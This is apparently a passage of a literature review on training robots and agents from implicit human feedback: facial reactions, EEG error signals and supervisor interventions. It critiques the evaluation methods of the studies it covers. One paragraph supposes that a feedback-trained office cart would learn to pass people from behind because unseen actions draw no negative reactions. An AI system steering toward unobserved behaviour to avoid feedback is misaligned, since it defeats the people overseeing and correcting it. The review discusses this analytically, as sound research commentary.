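In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) fitted volunteers with a neckband whose two infrared cameras pointed up at the chin and cheeks. The volunteers watched ten videos of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten in which nothing eventful happened. Software turned the infrared images into 52 measures of facial movement and three of head rotation. Each volunteer first spent about five minutes copying expressions to calibrate the device, which no passer-by would do. The study is still useful because it gives the detector a much better view of a face than a cart would get.

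The best model was right 65.8% of the time on people who were not in its training data. Always answering "neutral" would have scored about 58%, the share of frames that were neutral. The gap in macro F1 was wider, at 0.637 against about 0.37, so the model had clearly learned something. A model using features extracted from an ordinary front-facing camera reached 60.6%. Networks that worked on raw frames from either device scored 51.5% and 53.0%, less than the constant answer. The models' scores are probably a little high, because the researchers chose among models by their accuracy on the test data.

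When the researchers instead trained the neckband model on 5% of one person's data, about 15 seconds of video, and tested it on most of the rest, accuracy rose to 84.7%. If so little video is really enough, an office could feasibly train the cart on each employee's reactions.

However, the researchers selected the 5% at random, and a face usually looks much the same half a second later. If they drew single frames, about 70% of the test frames would lie within one second of a training frame of the same person. The detector could then do well by matching near-identical frames, without learning how that person generally reacts to failures. Parreira and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, so it remains an inference from their method. When they tested the software that reconstructs faces from the infrared images, they divided each person's recording into consecutive blocks, which largely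 avoids the problem.

The same doubt applies to BADNet's scores of 90% to 95%. Under the failure-time method, the researchers took more than 100 frames from an average reaction video of 18.5 seconds, or about one every sixth of a second. They do not say whether they assigned whole videos or single frames to the test set. If they assigned single frames, nearly every test frame was taken within a fraction of a second of a training frame.

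In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) used recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed several times in succession, and trained a separate model for each person. When they shuffled each person's data at random and held out a fifth for testing, average accuracy was 93.5%. When they trained on neutral frames and reactions to the first error, then tested on reactions to later errors, accuracy fell to 74%. They attribute the drop to differences in how people respond to repeated errors, which is plausible, since people grow more visibly frustrated. But the second test also removed error frames from the training data that were nearly identical to the test frames, so either could explain the drop. The study also labelled every frame before the first error as neutral and every frame after it as error, so a model could have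 learned to detect anything that changed during the session, such as a person slumping in their chair.

Liu and colleagues did not test on new people. A better test of how well a detector learns one person's reactions would be to train it on that person's reactions to some failures, then test it on their reactions to different failures on another day.

The best result on people not seen in training comes from a model that uses information from their earlier trials with the robot. *REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people interacting with a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley of emergency drugs and equipment. The robot told people which drawer to open. Each participant went through five trials in random order, one without a failure and four with failures such as the robot misunderstanding the request or suggesting the wrong drawer. A model classified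 each three-second window as before or after the failure, using only facial and head movements. On held-out people, it reached a macro F1 of 0.80 when it carried information over from a person's earlier trials, compared with 0.68 for a simpler model that treated every trial separately.

So a detector may be able to adapt to a stranger within a few encounters, which would suit an office cart. Some of the improvement may come from the experiment's design, though. After each trial, the model's memory recorded whether that trial had contained a failure. Each person had only one trial without a failure, so once it was over, every remaining trial had to contain one. The trials also followed a fixed pattern of request, answer and reaction, so elapsed time was itself a clue. Pioldi and colleagues also used the held-out people to decide when to stop training. The model may still have used faces, but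 it would probably score below 0.80 in a hospital corridor, where failures follow no fixed pattern. It was also much worse at telling the four types of failure apart, with F1 scores from 0.22 to 0.40.

### Using a detector in a working robot

Many of these scores come from short clips that researchers selected in advance, whereas a working robot gets a continuous stream in which errors are rare. Cao and colleagues simulated this with 20 sessions from five new people, using a baseline that drew on voices and words as well as faces. It detected 39.54% of the robot's departures from its design and raised 163 false alarms. These figures are consistent with 34 errors detected out of 86, which would mean that about one alarm in six was correct. At the dataset's average session length, the test recordings ran to about three hours, so the baseline raised a false alarm almost once a minute.

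The same baseline detected only 29.03% of the moments when users interrupted to correct the robot, and about one alarm in twelve was correct. Its accuracy on separate three-second windows was 97%, but about 97% of windows in the dataset contained no correction, so always predicting "no correction" would score about the same. Two teams beat these baselines.

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Suppose the office cart fails in 5% of its encounters and its detector is about as good as the neckband model was on new people. That model recognised roughly two thirds of failures and two thirds of neutral moments. In 1,000 encounters, the detector would flag 33 of the 50 failures and about 317 of the 950 encounters without a failure, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. With the accuracy the neckband model reached on familiar people, the share would still be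 below one in four.

In *Modeling human response to robot errors for timely error detection* (2022) and *On using social signals to enable flexible error-aware HRI* (2023), Maia Stiber, Russell Taylor and Chien-Ming Huang worked on making such signals usable. According to Bremers and colleagues' summary, the 2023 study covered people who assembled things with a robot, cooked with it or taught it by demonstration. Reactions varied with the context of the failure, but facial expressions looked promising as an input in all three activities. The "error-aware" robot of Stiber, Taylor and Huang uses reactions in addition to people's explicit reports and the robot's information about its task.

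Combining sources in this way is probably the most realistic use of current detectors. A raised eyebrow is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence when the cart's tray has just become 200 grams lighter. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the robot responds to them. One a minute does almost no harm if the cart only checks its own sensors, but the cart will block the corridor if it stops each time. Using the detector's output to train a policy requires even greater reliability, because the robot also learns from the false alarms.

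### Unnoticed failures and unrelated reactions

A detector of this type can detect a failure only if somebody visibly reacts to it. Some viewers in the BAD recordings never reacted to anything. The users in Cao and colleagues' study did not react to every error either, even though each was talking to the machine one-on-one. Customers at the hallway coffee robot reacted to nearly all of its errors, but they were waiting for their drinks. If the office cart spills coffee by the lift when nobody is around, the detector has no reaction to use.

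A detector that relies on people's reactions is limited by how often they visibly react, and better software cannot raise that limit. If people visibly react to 30% of a cart's failures, a perfect detector would find 30% of the failures. One that recognises 80% of those reactions would find 24%, plus any failures that happen to coincide with false alarms.

Test scores can hide this limit, depending on how the videos are labeled. When researchers hand-label the frames in which a viewer reacts, a failure that left the viewer unmoved counts as neutral, so a detector could score 100% while missing most of the failures. When the labels are based on the content of the video, such a failure counts as a miss. These labels lower the scores but are more accurate for judging a robot.

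A detector can also mistake a reaction to something else for a reaction to a failure. A woman who laughs at a text message as the cart rolls by may look just like a viewer who laughs at a robot falling over. Bremers and colleagues point out that to learn the difference, a detector would need recordings of people reacting strongly to things that aren't failures. The control videos don't provide many, because they show tasks going smoothly.

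BADNet does not distinguish a robot's failures from a person's. Its training videos showed both, with the same label, so a cart using it could count someone dropping a laptop as its own mistake.

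## Training an agent on facial reactions and brain signals

A detector can indicate that something has probably gone wrong, but the agent improves only if a training algorithm then changes its policy. The algorithm must determine which recent action caused the reaction, a problem called credit assignment, and how much more or less the agent should favor that action. The earliest systems used the reaction as the reward. EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues' method, uses the reaction as evidence about a reward that the agent cannot observe.

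### Reactions as reward

*Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2008) presented a way for the robot Robovie II to adapt to the person in front of it. The robot measured small body signals that suggested discomfort, then adjusted how close it stood, how much it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. Twelve people took part in the pilot study.

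The learning method was a policy gradient. In its simplest form, this kind of algorithm tries slightly different settings, compares the rewards, and moves the settings in the direction that raised the reward. This avoids much of the delay problem, because a setting such as standing distance stays the same for a whole stretch of interaction, so it hardly matters which second made the person lean back. The method would suit an office cart learning how much room to give people, but it would work less well for learning to avoid splashes, because a splash is over in a moment and the resulting scowl would count against everything the cart did in that stretch. Researchers are still working on the distance problem. *SensHRPS* (2025) looks for signs of comfort in people's eye movements as they face a tall, motionless humanoid, and notes that most studies still rely on questionnaires or on distances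 that people choose.

Other early systems compared a person's face before and after a particular action. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess robot for children whose reward was the change in a child's apparent mood after the robot tried to be supportive. The robot would have been rewarded even if the child had cheered up because of a good move. The paper also describes a tutoring robot that spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. Its reward combined measures of mood and engagement in fixed proportions, and it came to motivate different children in different ways. Its policy therefore responded to their reactions, although this alone does not mean that the children learned more.

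Much of the later work builds on TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009 for training an agent through a person's button presses. TAMER learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the feedback a person would give for action a in state s. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up future rewards, because a person who presses "bad" has usually taken the likely consequences into account.

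Because a button press arrives late, TAMER has to spread it over several recent actions. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, explain how Deep TAMER, a version with a neural network, does this. When feedback f arrives, the algorithm adjusts H to reduce

Σ (H(s, a) − f)²

where the sum runs over the recent pairs of state and action. If f is −1, the predictions for all of those actions move towards −1.

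Arakawa and colleagues tested this with a simulated human observer that gave 30% of its feedback immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. An algorithm that assumed no delay would credit the wrong action 70% of the time, and they found that ignoring the delay could make feedback harmful. Their algorithm was not given the true delays and treated all three as equally likely, so it always credited the right action along with two unrelated ones. Over many episodes, these errors partly cancel out, because harmless actions also occur shortly before praise, while bad actions keep occurring shortly before complaints.

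This works only if the delay is short and has a known limit. People at the hallway coffee robot took almost 19 seconds on average to react. If the office cart makes two decisions a second, a window of that length covers about 38 actions and still misses the slower reactions. Akalin and Loutfi add that social signals change gradually, which slows learning further.

DQN-TAMER combines H with Q, an ordinary estimate of the long-term reward from the task itself. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

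α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

and the weight α_h shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Human feedback thus guides the early exploration, and the task reward determines the final policy. In a simulated maze and a simulated taxi game, this learned better than Q alone, H alone, or a version that simply added the feedback to the task reward. The simulated observer sometimes missed an action and could leave before training ended. In a separate demonstration with a real person, a camera and an expression classifier supplied the feedback.

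Gradually shrinking the weight on people's reactions until the algorithm stops using them makes sense when the task has its own reliable score. It would be a mistake for a cart learning to behave politely around people, because their reactions may be its only information about what they dislike.

TAMER can still favour behaviour that people don't see, even though it does not score silence as zero. If H falls to −1 for close passes in full view but stays near a starting value of 0 for passes from behind, because nobody reacts to them, the cart will pass from behind.

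In their own experiment, Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario. Cameras recorded the visitors' faces, but only their key presses trained the agent, because the researchers could not process expressions reliably enough in real time. The researchers still told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent. Those visitors exaggerated their expressions, which made it easier for a model to predict their key presses from their faces. In a later simulation, an agent could learn from such predictions alone.

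An exaggerated smile that someone makes to train an agent is explicit feedback, so this result is weak evidence about bystanders. The model also used expressions from the moments when trainers pressed a key, which avoided the credit problem of working out what each expression was a reaction to. Bystanders in a corridor don't mark the moments they react to, so an agent learning from them would face that problem.

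### EMPATHIC: collecting reactions with known stakes

Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach. EMPATHIC has two stages. Researchers first record people watching a task whose rewards the researchers know, and train a reaction mapping on the recordings. An agent can then use the mapping on a task whose rewards it does not know.

For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a cartoon bus called Robotaxi drive around an 8×8 grid. The bus gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock, lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and scored 0 for everything else. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions. They gained or lost $1 for every point the bus gained or lost, and exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end.

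The payment supplies the labels for training. Researchers have no direct measure of how much a passer-by minds a splash, but a student who has just lost $5 presumably minds it about five times as much as losing $1. The researchers told observers in the instructions that their reactions would be recorded, but not that an agent would learn from them. Observers could also choose which vehicle to lease. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance, but Cui and colleagues hoped people would care more about a bus they had picked.

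The bus was deliberately designed to drive badly. After each collision or pickup, it chose at random whether to go for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars next, and at every step it had a 10% chance of choosing again. Observers therefore saw it head purposefully for a parked car, or turn away from a passenger at the last moment.

Before relying on a model, Cui and colleagues checked whether people could do the job. Six of them watched the observers' faces next to a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings pair by pair:

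τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Three objects make three pairs, so one ranking can score 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, and guessing averages 0. The six people averaged 0.209, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best averaged 0.569, or 78%, and one did worse than guessing. The faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most people could not make much use of it.

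### From video to a probability for each reward

The mapping starts with software that measures facial action units and head position in each video frame, at 30 frames a second. To detect nods and shakes, the mapping subtracts the head's average position and calculates how fast the head moves back and forth over the latest 50 frames. It then merges neighbouring frames into short blocks, keeping the highest value of each measure.

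Credit assignment depends on the choice of window. Two of the researchers had marked when each gesture began. Frowns and nods most often started about 1.5 seconds after an event, and reactions across all gestures tended to fall between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. In a random search over windows within that range, the best one started at the event and ran through twelve more blocks. The mapping therefore attributes any facial movement in that window to the event at its start.

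That works in Robotaxi because collisions and pickups are usually separated by steps where nothing happens. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict quantities that have a value at every step, such as whether the bus had just made the best possible move, but those models only memorised their training data. This is probably because two neighbouring steps have almost the same video but may have different labels. A cart that constantly steers among people would have the same problem.

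The markings are also evidence against assigning each expression a fixed value, as earlier systems did. Smiles were common, but they were not particularly associated with either gains or losses.

A small neural network takes the window and returns probabilities for the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. Training minimises

L = −log p(true reward) − 2 log p(true sign) + ‖a − o‖

where p(true sign) is the probability of getting at least the sign right, a is the list of gestures that the researchers marked in the window, and o is the network's prediction of that list. Suppose the bus has hit a parked car and the network gives −5 a probability of 0.5. The first part costs −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 regardless of where the other half of the probability goes. If it goes to −1, the sign is certainly right and the middle part adds nothing. If it goes to +6, the middle part adds 2 × 0.69 ≈ 1.39. The network thus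 learns that mistaking a disaster for a success is worse than mistaking it for a nuisance. Predicting gestures is an extra exercise that helps it learn from so few people.

The network receives no information about the game. This makes the mapping harder to learn, but it lets researchers try the same mapping on a different task.

### Updating a belief about the rewards

In the second stage, the agent is given the values of three kinds of object (+6, −1 and −5), but not which kind has which value. It starts by giving each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6.

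Suppose the bus hits an object of type A while someone watches. From the person's face, the mapping gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The bus then hits an object of type B, and the mapping gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the same values. For each ranking, the agent multiplies the probabilities of the values that the ranking assigns to A and B. It then divides each of the six products by their sum, 0.71, to get its new belief.

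| A | B | C | Product | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.35 |
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.21 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.21 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.08 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.08 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.06 |

The probability of the ranking with A at +6 and B at −5 has risen from about 0.17 to 0.35. The agent drives as if the most likely ranking were true, so it now heads for A. Individually weak readings can add up to a fairly confident belief. If the mapping gave the same readings for another A and another B, this probability would rise to 0.54, and a third such pair would raise it to 0.68.

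The agent's objective here depends on the objects, and it uses the face only to learn which ones to pursue, so it can skip the update whenever the camera loses sight of the face.

The calculation multiplies probabilities as if each reaction were independent evidence, so an observer who grins for a minute about something else can push the belief a long way in the wrong direction. It also uses the probability of a reward given a face as if it were the probability of a face given a reward, which works here only if the three rewards were about equally common in training. They roughly were in Robotaxi, since the bus went for each kind of object equally often. In a corridor where 95% of passes bother nobody, the algorithm would have to correct for how common each outcome is. The method also relies on a list of three objects with three known values, which an office doesn't have.

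### How well EMPATHIC worked

Cui and colleagues held out one of each observer's three episodes for testing. On those 17 episodes, the mapping ranked the objects significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024, meaning that guessing would do this well about once in 400 attempts). Without the gesture exercise, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). The mapping had trained on other episodes of the same people, so the test was not subject-independent. This matters because published failure detectors do much worse on people they weren't trained on.

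The live test did use new people. Ten of them each watched one session while the bus updated its belief from their faces and changed its driving accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than a random policy would. This mostly means it finished above zero, because a random policy hits the three kinds of object about equally often and so earns about nothing (6 − 1 − 5 = 0).

This shows little more than that the whole loop can run. The test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the ten participants were friends of the researchers who watched at home, without payment or a practice drive. Cui and colleagues reasonably suspect that these conditions made the results worse, though friends may also be more attentive than strangers or know more about the project. The comparison was with random driving. A more demanding comparison would have given the same algorithm recordings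 of someone watching a different session, to check that the faces themselves made the difference. The belief settled firmly on the rankings that put passengers first in only three of the ten sessions.

The most interesting result is that the mapping transferred to another task. Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for any other object. The researchers had trained the mapping on Robotaxi to tell only positive from negative rewards. For each of eight arm movements, they averaged its output over the whole movement and over everyone who had watched it. Ranking the movements by this average correlated with ranking them by true reward (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). If there were no ties, this would mean that 85% of pairs were in the right order.

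With only eight movements, misplacing one would change the result noticeably, and the mapping had already been trained on these faces. Each average also covered about a dozen people, whereas the cart has only one person's reaction when it splashes a man in an empty corridor.

EMPATHIC was also better at telling good from bad than bad from worse. People's gestures looked much the same after losing $1 as after losing $5. In a test of different starting beliefs, the hardest error to correct was a strong belief in a ranking that placed passengers correctly but swapped the two penalties. This hardly matters for Robotaxi, since the bus should go for passengers either way, but the size of the penalty for a splash determines whether the cart waits or squeezes past.

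### Error signals from the brain

Error-related potentials might solve part of the credit problem, because the brain produces them involuntarily and soon after a person notices a mistake. Many earlier systems treated them as a binary signal. Kim and colleagues instead used a reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person perceived an error.

The recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot behave unexpectedly, with 32 electrodes on the scalp. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second windows aligned with known events and trained a decoder to tell errors from non-errors. They left out one person at a time, which makes the test subject-independent. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, although for a few people it was barely better than chance. These scores compare well with those of facial detectors, but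 aligning the windows with known events gave the decoder a considerable advantage.

Nobody was watching while the new robot learned. It was a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without touching a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread, and the software replayed the old recordings as feedback. Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward added hand-written points for staying close to an ideal path. The remaining one combined task signals with the decoded brain signal. These are the average results from the last third of training:

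| Reward during training | Success rate | Path efficiency | Deviation from the ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With decoded brain signals | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

With the brain signals, the arm succeeded about two times in five at a task it never learned without them. Kim and colleagues call this comparable to the dense reward, which is generous, though results varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. The brain signals did not improve path efficiency over the sparse reward. Raising the brain signal's weight from the default 0.1 to 0.7 sped up learning and produced the highest returns.

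The more serious reservation is that the 12 people had never seen this arm, so their brains could not have reacted to its mistakes. Some rule in the simulation must have decided when the arm was making an error and triggered a recording of an error response. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoded brain response, but it does not show that a person's brain activity can teach a robot something its engineers had not already specified, such as how much room people like it to leave around a bottle.

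With a reward of 1 − p, the arm also receives reward whenever no one perceives an error, even while it does nothing. The task signals have to counteract that.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis (Kim, 2025), reports the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication. The method requires an electrode cap, which visitors to an office will not be wearing, so it could at best serve a robot's regular users.

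### Predicting what people prefer

A reaction may also indicate which of two acceptable behaviours someone prefers. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, recorded 194 people by webcam as they played two online games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner came to help while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it came only after shooting them all. Afterwards, 60% of players preferred the late help, 26% preferred the early help and 14% had no preference.

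The researchers then trained four standard types of model to predict each player's answer, always testing on a player the model had not seen. They scored the models by macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the three possible answers. A model that always predicts "late" scores 0.25.

| Model | Survey answers only | Survey answers and nonverbal reactions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
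| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Reactions slightly helped three of the four models. Adding game information, such as scores and how often the partner crossed the screen, raised the best score to 0.60.

Even the small gain may be partly an artefact. The table gives the best result for each combination, and including reactions gave the researchers many more versions to choose from. They prepared the survey answers in four ways and the reactions in twenty, which makes up to 80 versions with reactions and 4 without, all scored on the same 194 players. The best of 80 noisy scores will tend to beat the best of 4 even if the extra data are useless.

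Every model also had the player's survey answers, including how much they had liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying they had found it. Those two answers were the most informative inputs in the random forest. The study therefore suggests that faces add information to a questionnaire, but it did not test faces without a questionnaire, and the cart doesn't have one. Candon and colleagues also did not use the predictions to train the partner.

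### Reactions that fade

Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) released two datasets in *REACT* for studying reactions and deliberate ratings together. In one, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot called Nao and rated it with key presses while playing. In the other, 40 people posed for six photographs taken by a robot that told jokes and moved its head between shots.

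*Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) adds up the activity of all the facial action units as a rough measure of how expressive people were. Players' faces moved more when the robot came to help in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. But in the later games the robot came only once, at the end, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of time. A better comparison is between the robot's first visit in game three and its last visit in game four, and players reacted more to the first. With the robot photographer, people became slightly less expressive over the whole session, but more expressive in the run-up to each photograph. The trends were weak, and much else affected how expressive people were.

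If this fading is general, it is a problem for both ways of using reactions. If a cart lost a point for every frown, its reward would rise over its first weeks in an office even if its driving didn't change. A cart that used frowns as evidence would gradually infer that people had stopped minding, unless its observation function accounted for people getting used to it. Candon recommends models that take the history of an interaction into account. The dissertation's own learning method takes its implicit feedback from what people do with the ingredients as they make a pizza with a robot, not from their faces.

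## Interruptions, corrections and help as feedback

Stopping a robot, pushing its arm aside or doing part of its job takes more effort than frowning, so people do it more selectively. These interventions can also show the robot what it should have done. Customers stepped in during almost half of the hallway coffee robot's errors, though hardly any passers-by helped the robot stuck on a campus path. Most research on interventions concerns supervisors whose job is to watch a robot and take over when necessary, and they pay far more attention than a bystander would.

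An intervention is explicit feedback if the person means to teach the robot, and implicit feedback otherwise. Papers on the subject often use the terms differently, calling the timing of an intervention implicit and the movements the person demonstrates explicit.

### Why people step in, and why they don't

People step in when they expect the robot to do noticeably worse without them. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, express this as a probability:

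P(intervention) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q(s, a) is the value of what the person would do in state s, E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, which is above one half if the expected gain exceeds the effort.

In the earlier corridor example, waiting for a woman to pass was worth 2.62 and squeezing past her was worth −1.76. A supervisor who expects the cart to squeeze past can therefore gain 4.38 by stopping it. If the stop button is close and the effort of pressing it is 3, the probability of a stop is about 92%. If the button is across the room and the effort is 5, the probability falls to 27%. If the button is close but the supervisor thinks the cart has an 80% chance of waiting, the expected gain is only 0.88 and the probability is below 2%,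 even if the cart is about to squeeze past.

So when nobody steps in, the robot may have behaved well, or the supervisor may have thought a mistake wasn't worth the effort of correcting, or trusted the robot too much. The formula also assumes that somebody is watching. Suppose 10% of the cart's passes are dangerous, and an attentive supervisor stops 90% of those and none of the safe ones. If the supervisor always watches, a pass without a stop has about a 1% chance of having been dangerous. If they watch only a fifth of the time, the chance is about 8%, close to the original 10%, so the lack of a stop is almost no evidence that the pass was safe.

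### Learning from the timing

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat silence as approval. They assume that the expert regards some combinations of state and action as good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The robot learns a cost Q(s, a), where lower is better (the reverse of the formula above), and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each episode places three kinds of constraint on Q, with B as a fixed threshold:

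- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the expert let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's actions shortly before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that the expert took and every alternative a′

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If the expert allowed an action whose cost is 0.4 above B, the penalty is 0.4.

An algorithm that only copies the expert's takeovers uses just the last constraint, and Spencer and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for takeovers. A cart that copied only emergency stops would learn to brake when it was already too close to people, rather than to keep its distance. They also prove that the first two constraints are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy in their setting, so an expert could train the agent with a stop button, without having to steer it.

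They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, or about three metres of driving, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions after 311 samples of expert driving, about a minute's worth. HG-DAgger, an algorithm that learns only from the takeovers, needed 223, but its steering was about 60% jerkier. So also learning from the times when the expert did not take over made the driving smoother, but the car did not learn to avoid collisions any sooner. The expert had also trained to intervene very consistently. In a separate simulated racing game, where the simulated expert scored similar situations very differently, this inconsistency limited how well the car could ever drive.

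*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the timing of a person's interventions as the reward signal. The step just before an intervention scores −1, every other step scores 0, and the robot learns from these scores through ordinary reinforcement learning. The person's corrections don't have to be good, because the robot isn't required to copy them. People can often see that a robot is about to fail even if they can't do the task well themselves.

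Luo and colleagues simulated experts with separate levels of skill and judgement. Whenever a reference value function rated the expert's action sufficiently higher than the robot's, the expert stepped in with some probability, such as 95%. The researchers compared this with stepping in at random. The table gives some of the final scores, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task, and the expert's own score | Timing based on judgement | Random timing | HG-DAgger |
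|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

Well-timed interventions made an enormous difference when the expert was poor. With a good expert, the walking robot did almost as well when the interventions were randomly timed, so timing can't have been its only source of information. It probably also learned from the expert's movements, which went into its training data along with a small starting dataset.

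On a real robot arm with a human operator, the method learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded 100% of the time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. Nobody had to write a reward function for either task, which is particularly useful for the cloth because it's hard to specify "unfolded" in code.

### One robot, two supervisors

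Both methods rely on a threshold that differs from person to person. A patient supervisor might stop the office cart twice in 100 trips and a strict one eight times, even though it drives the same way for both. With a reward of −1 per stop, the cart averages −0.02 per trip with the patient supervisor and −0.08 with the strict one. Suppose new software halves the number of stops under either supervisor, and the office tests it on the strict supervisor's shift. The cart gets four stops in 100 trips, twice as many as the old software got from the patient supervisor. An algorithm that ignores who is on duty would rate the old software higher.

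A fourfold difference in stops doesn't require a fourfold difference in tolerance. Suppose the expected loss at the worst moment of a trip follows an exponential distribution, so that small losses are common and large ones rare. The probability of a stop is then

P(stop) = e^(−threshold / average loss)

The patient supervisor's threshold is 3.9 times the average loss and the strict supervisor's is 2.5 times. If the cart's average loss halves, the strict supervisor will stop it about 6 times in 1,000 trips and the patient one about 4 times in 10,000. The cart could then work for months under the patient supervisor without learning whether it was still improving.

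Treating silence as approval also makes the training labels inconsistent. About six trips in every 100 are bad enough for the strict supervisor to stop but not for the patient one, so the same behaviour is labelled bad on one shift and good enough on the other. An algorithm could estimate a separate threshold for each supervisor, provided it is told who is watching and both supervisors see similar trips.

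How readily an expert intervenes also affects how much a robot can learn. When Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a simulated driving expert took over, the car learned less from very strict and very passive experts than from those in between. The strict expert took over before the car could make instructive mistakes, and the passive one rarely corrected it.

### How real people time their interventions

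Luo and colleagues' simulated experts react to a single bad action. Real people apparently wait to see whether the robot is getting anywhere. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What distinguished the takeovers was that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Their model gives an intervention a high probability when

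V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V estimates how promising the situation is and δ is the least progress that people will tolerate. An earlier paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), made a similar observation about remote operators, who tended to step in when the robot had trouble getting into a difficult part of the task and hand back control once it was through.

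This matters for credit assignment. If someone takes over after the cart has hesitated in a doorway for ten seconds, the last step before the takeover was no worse than the 20 before it, yet Luo and colleagues' method penalises only that step. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the method with four people supervising simulated robots, and it failed to learn within the time allowed. The penalty may not be the main reason, because a method without one also failed.

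The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations, and people often chose a different solution from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as gripping an object from the other side. Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as suggestions. It gives the robot a small bonus for the steps in which a person is in control, so that it explores similar actions, and the bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the robot's earlier actions with the bonus, so the robot would come to value whatever had made someone step in. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps a second estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonus.

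On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods tested. It also improved a pretrained two-armed robot, which put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none for the best alternative, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30%. However, only one person supervised the training on the real arm, and Q-OIL needs a separate signal for success at the task. A cart can detect that it has delivered a coffee, but not whether it was considerate on the way.

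Researchers hope that robots will keep learning this way once deployed. Sirius, a 2023 method, was designed for that. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that it copies the robot's own actions whenever nobody intervenes, though with a different weight from people's corrections, so it too treats silence as approval. Their own method instead fits the probability formula above to both the interventions and the silences. With one person supervising a real robot arm, it learned to put a block through a matching hole 80% of the time after 12 practice attempts, while Sirius and similar methods hardly improved. However, this was a laboratory test with an attentive supervisor, and Teegavarapu and colleagues leave less controlled settings to future work.

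### Physical corrections

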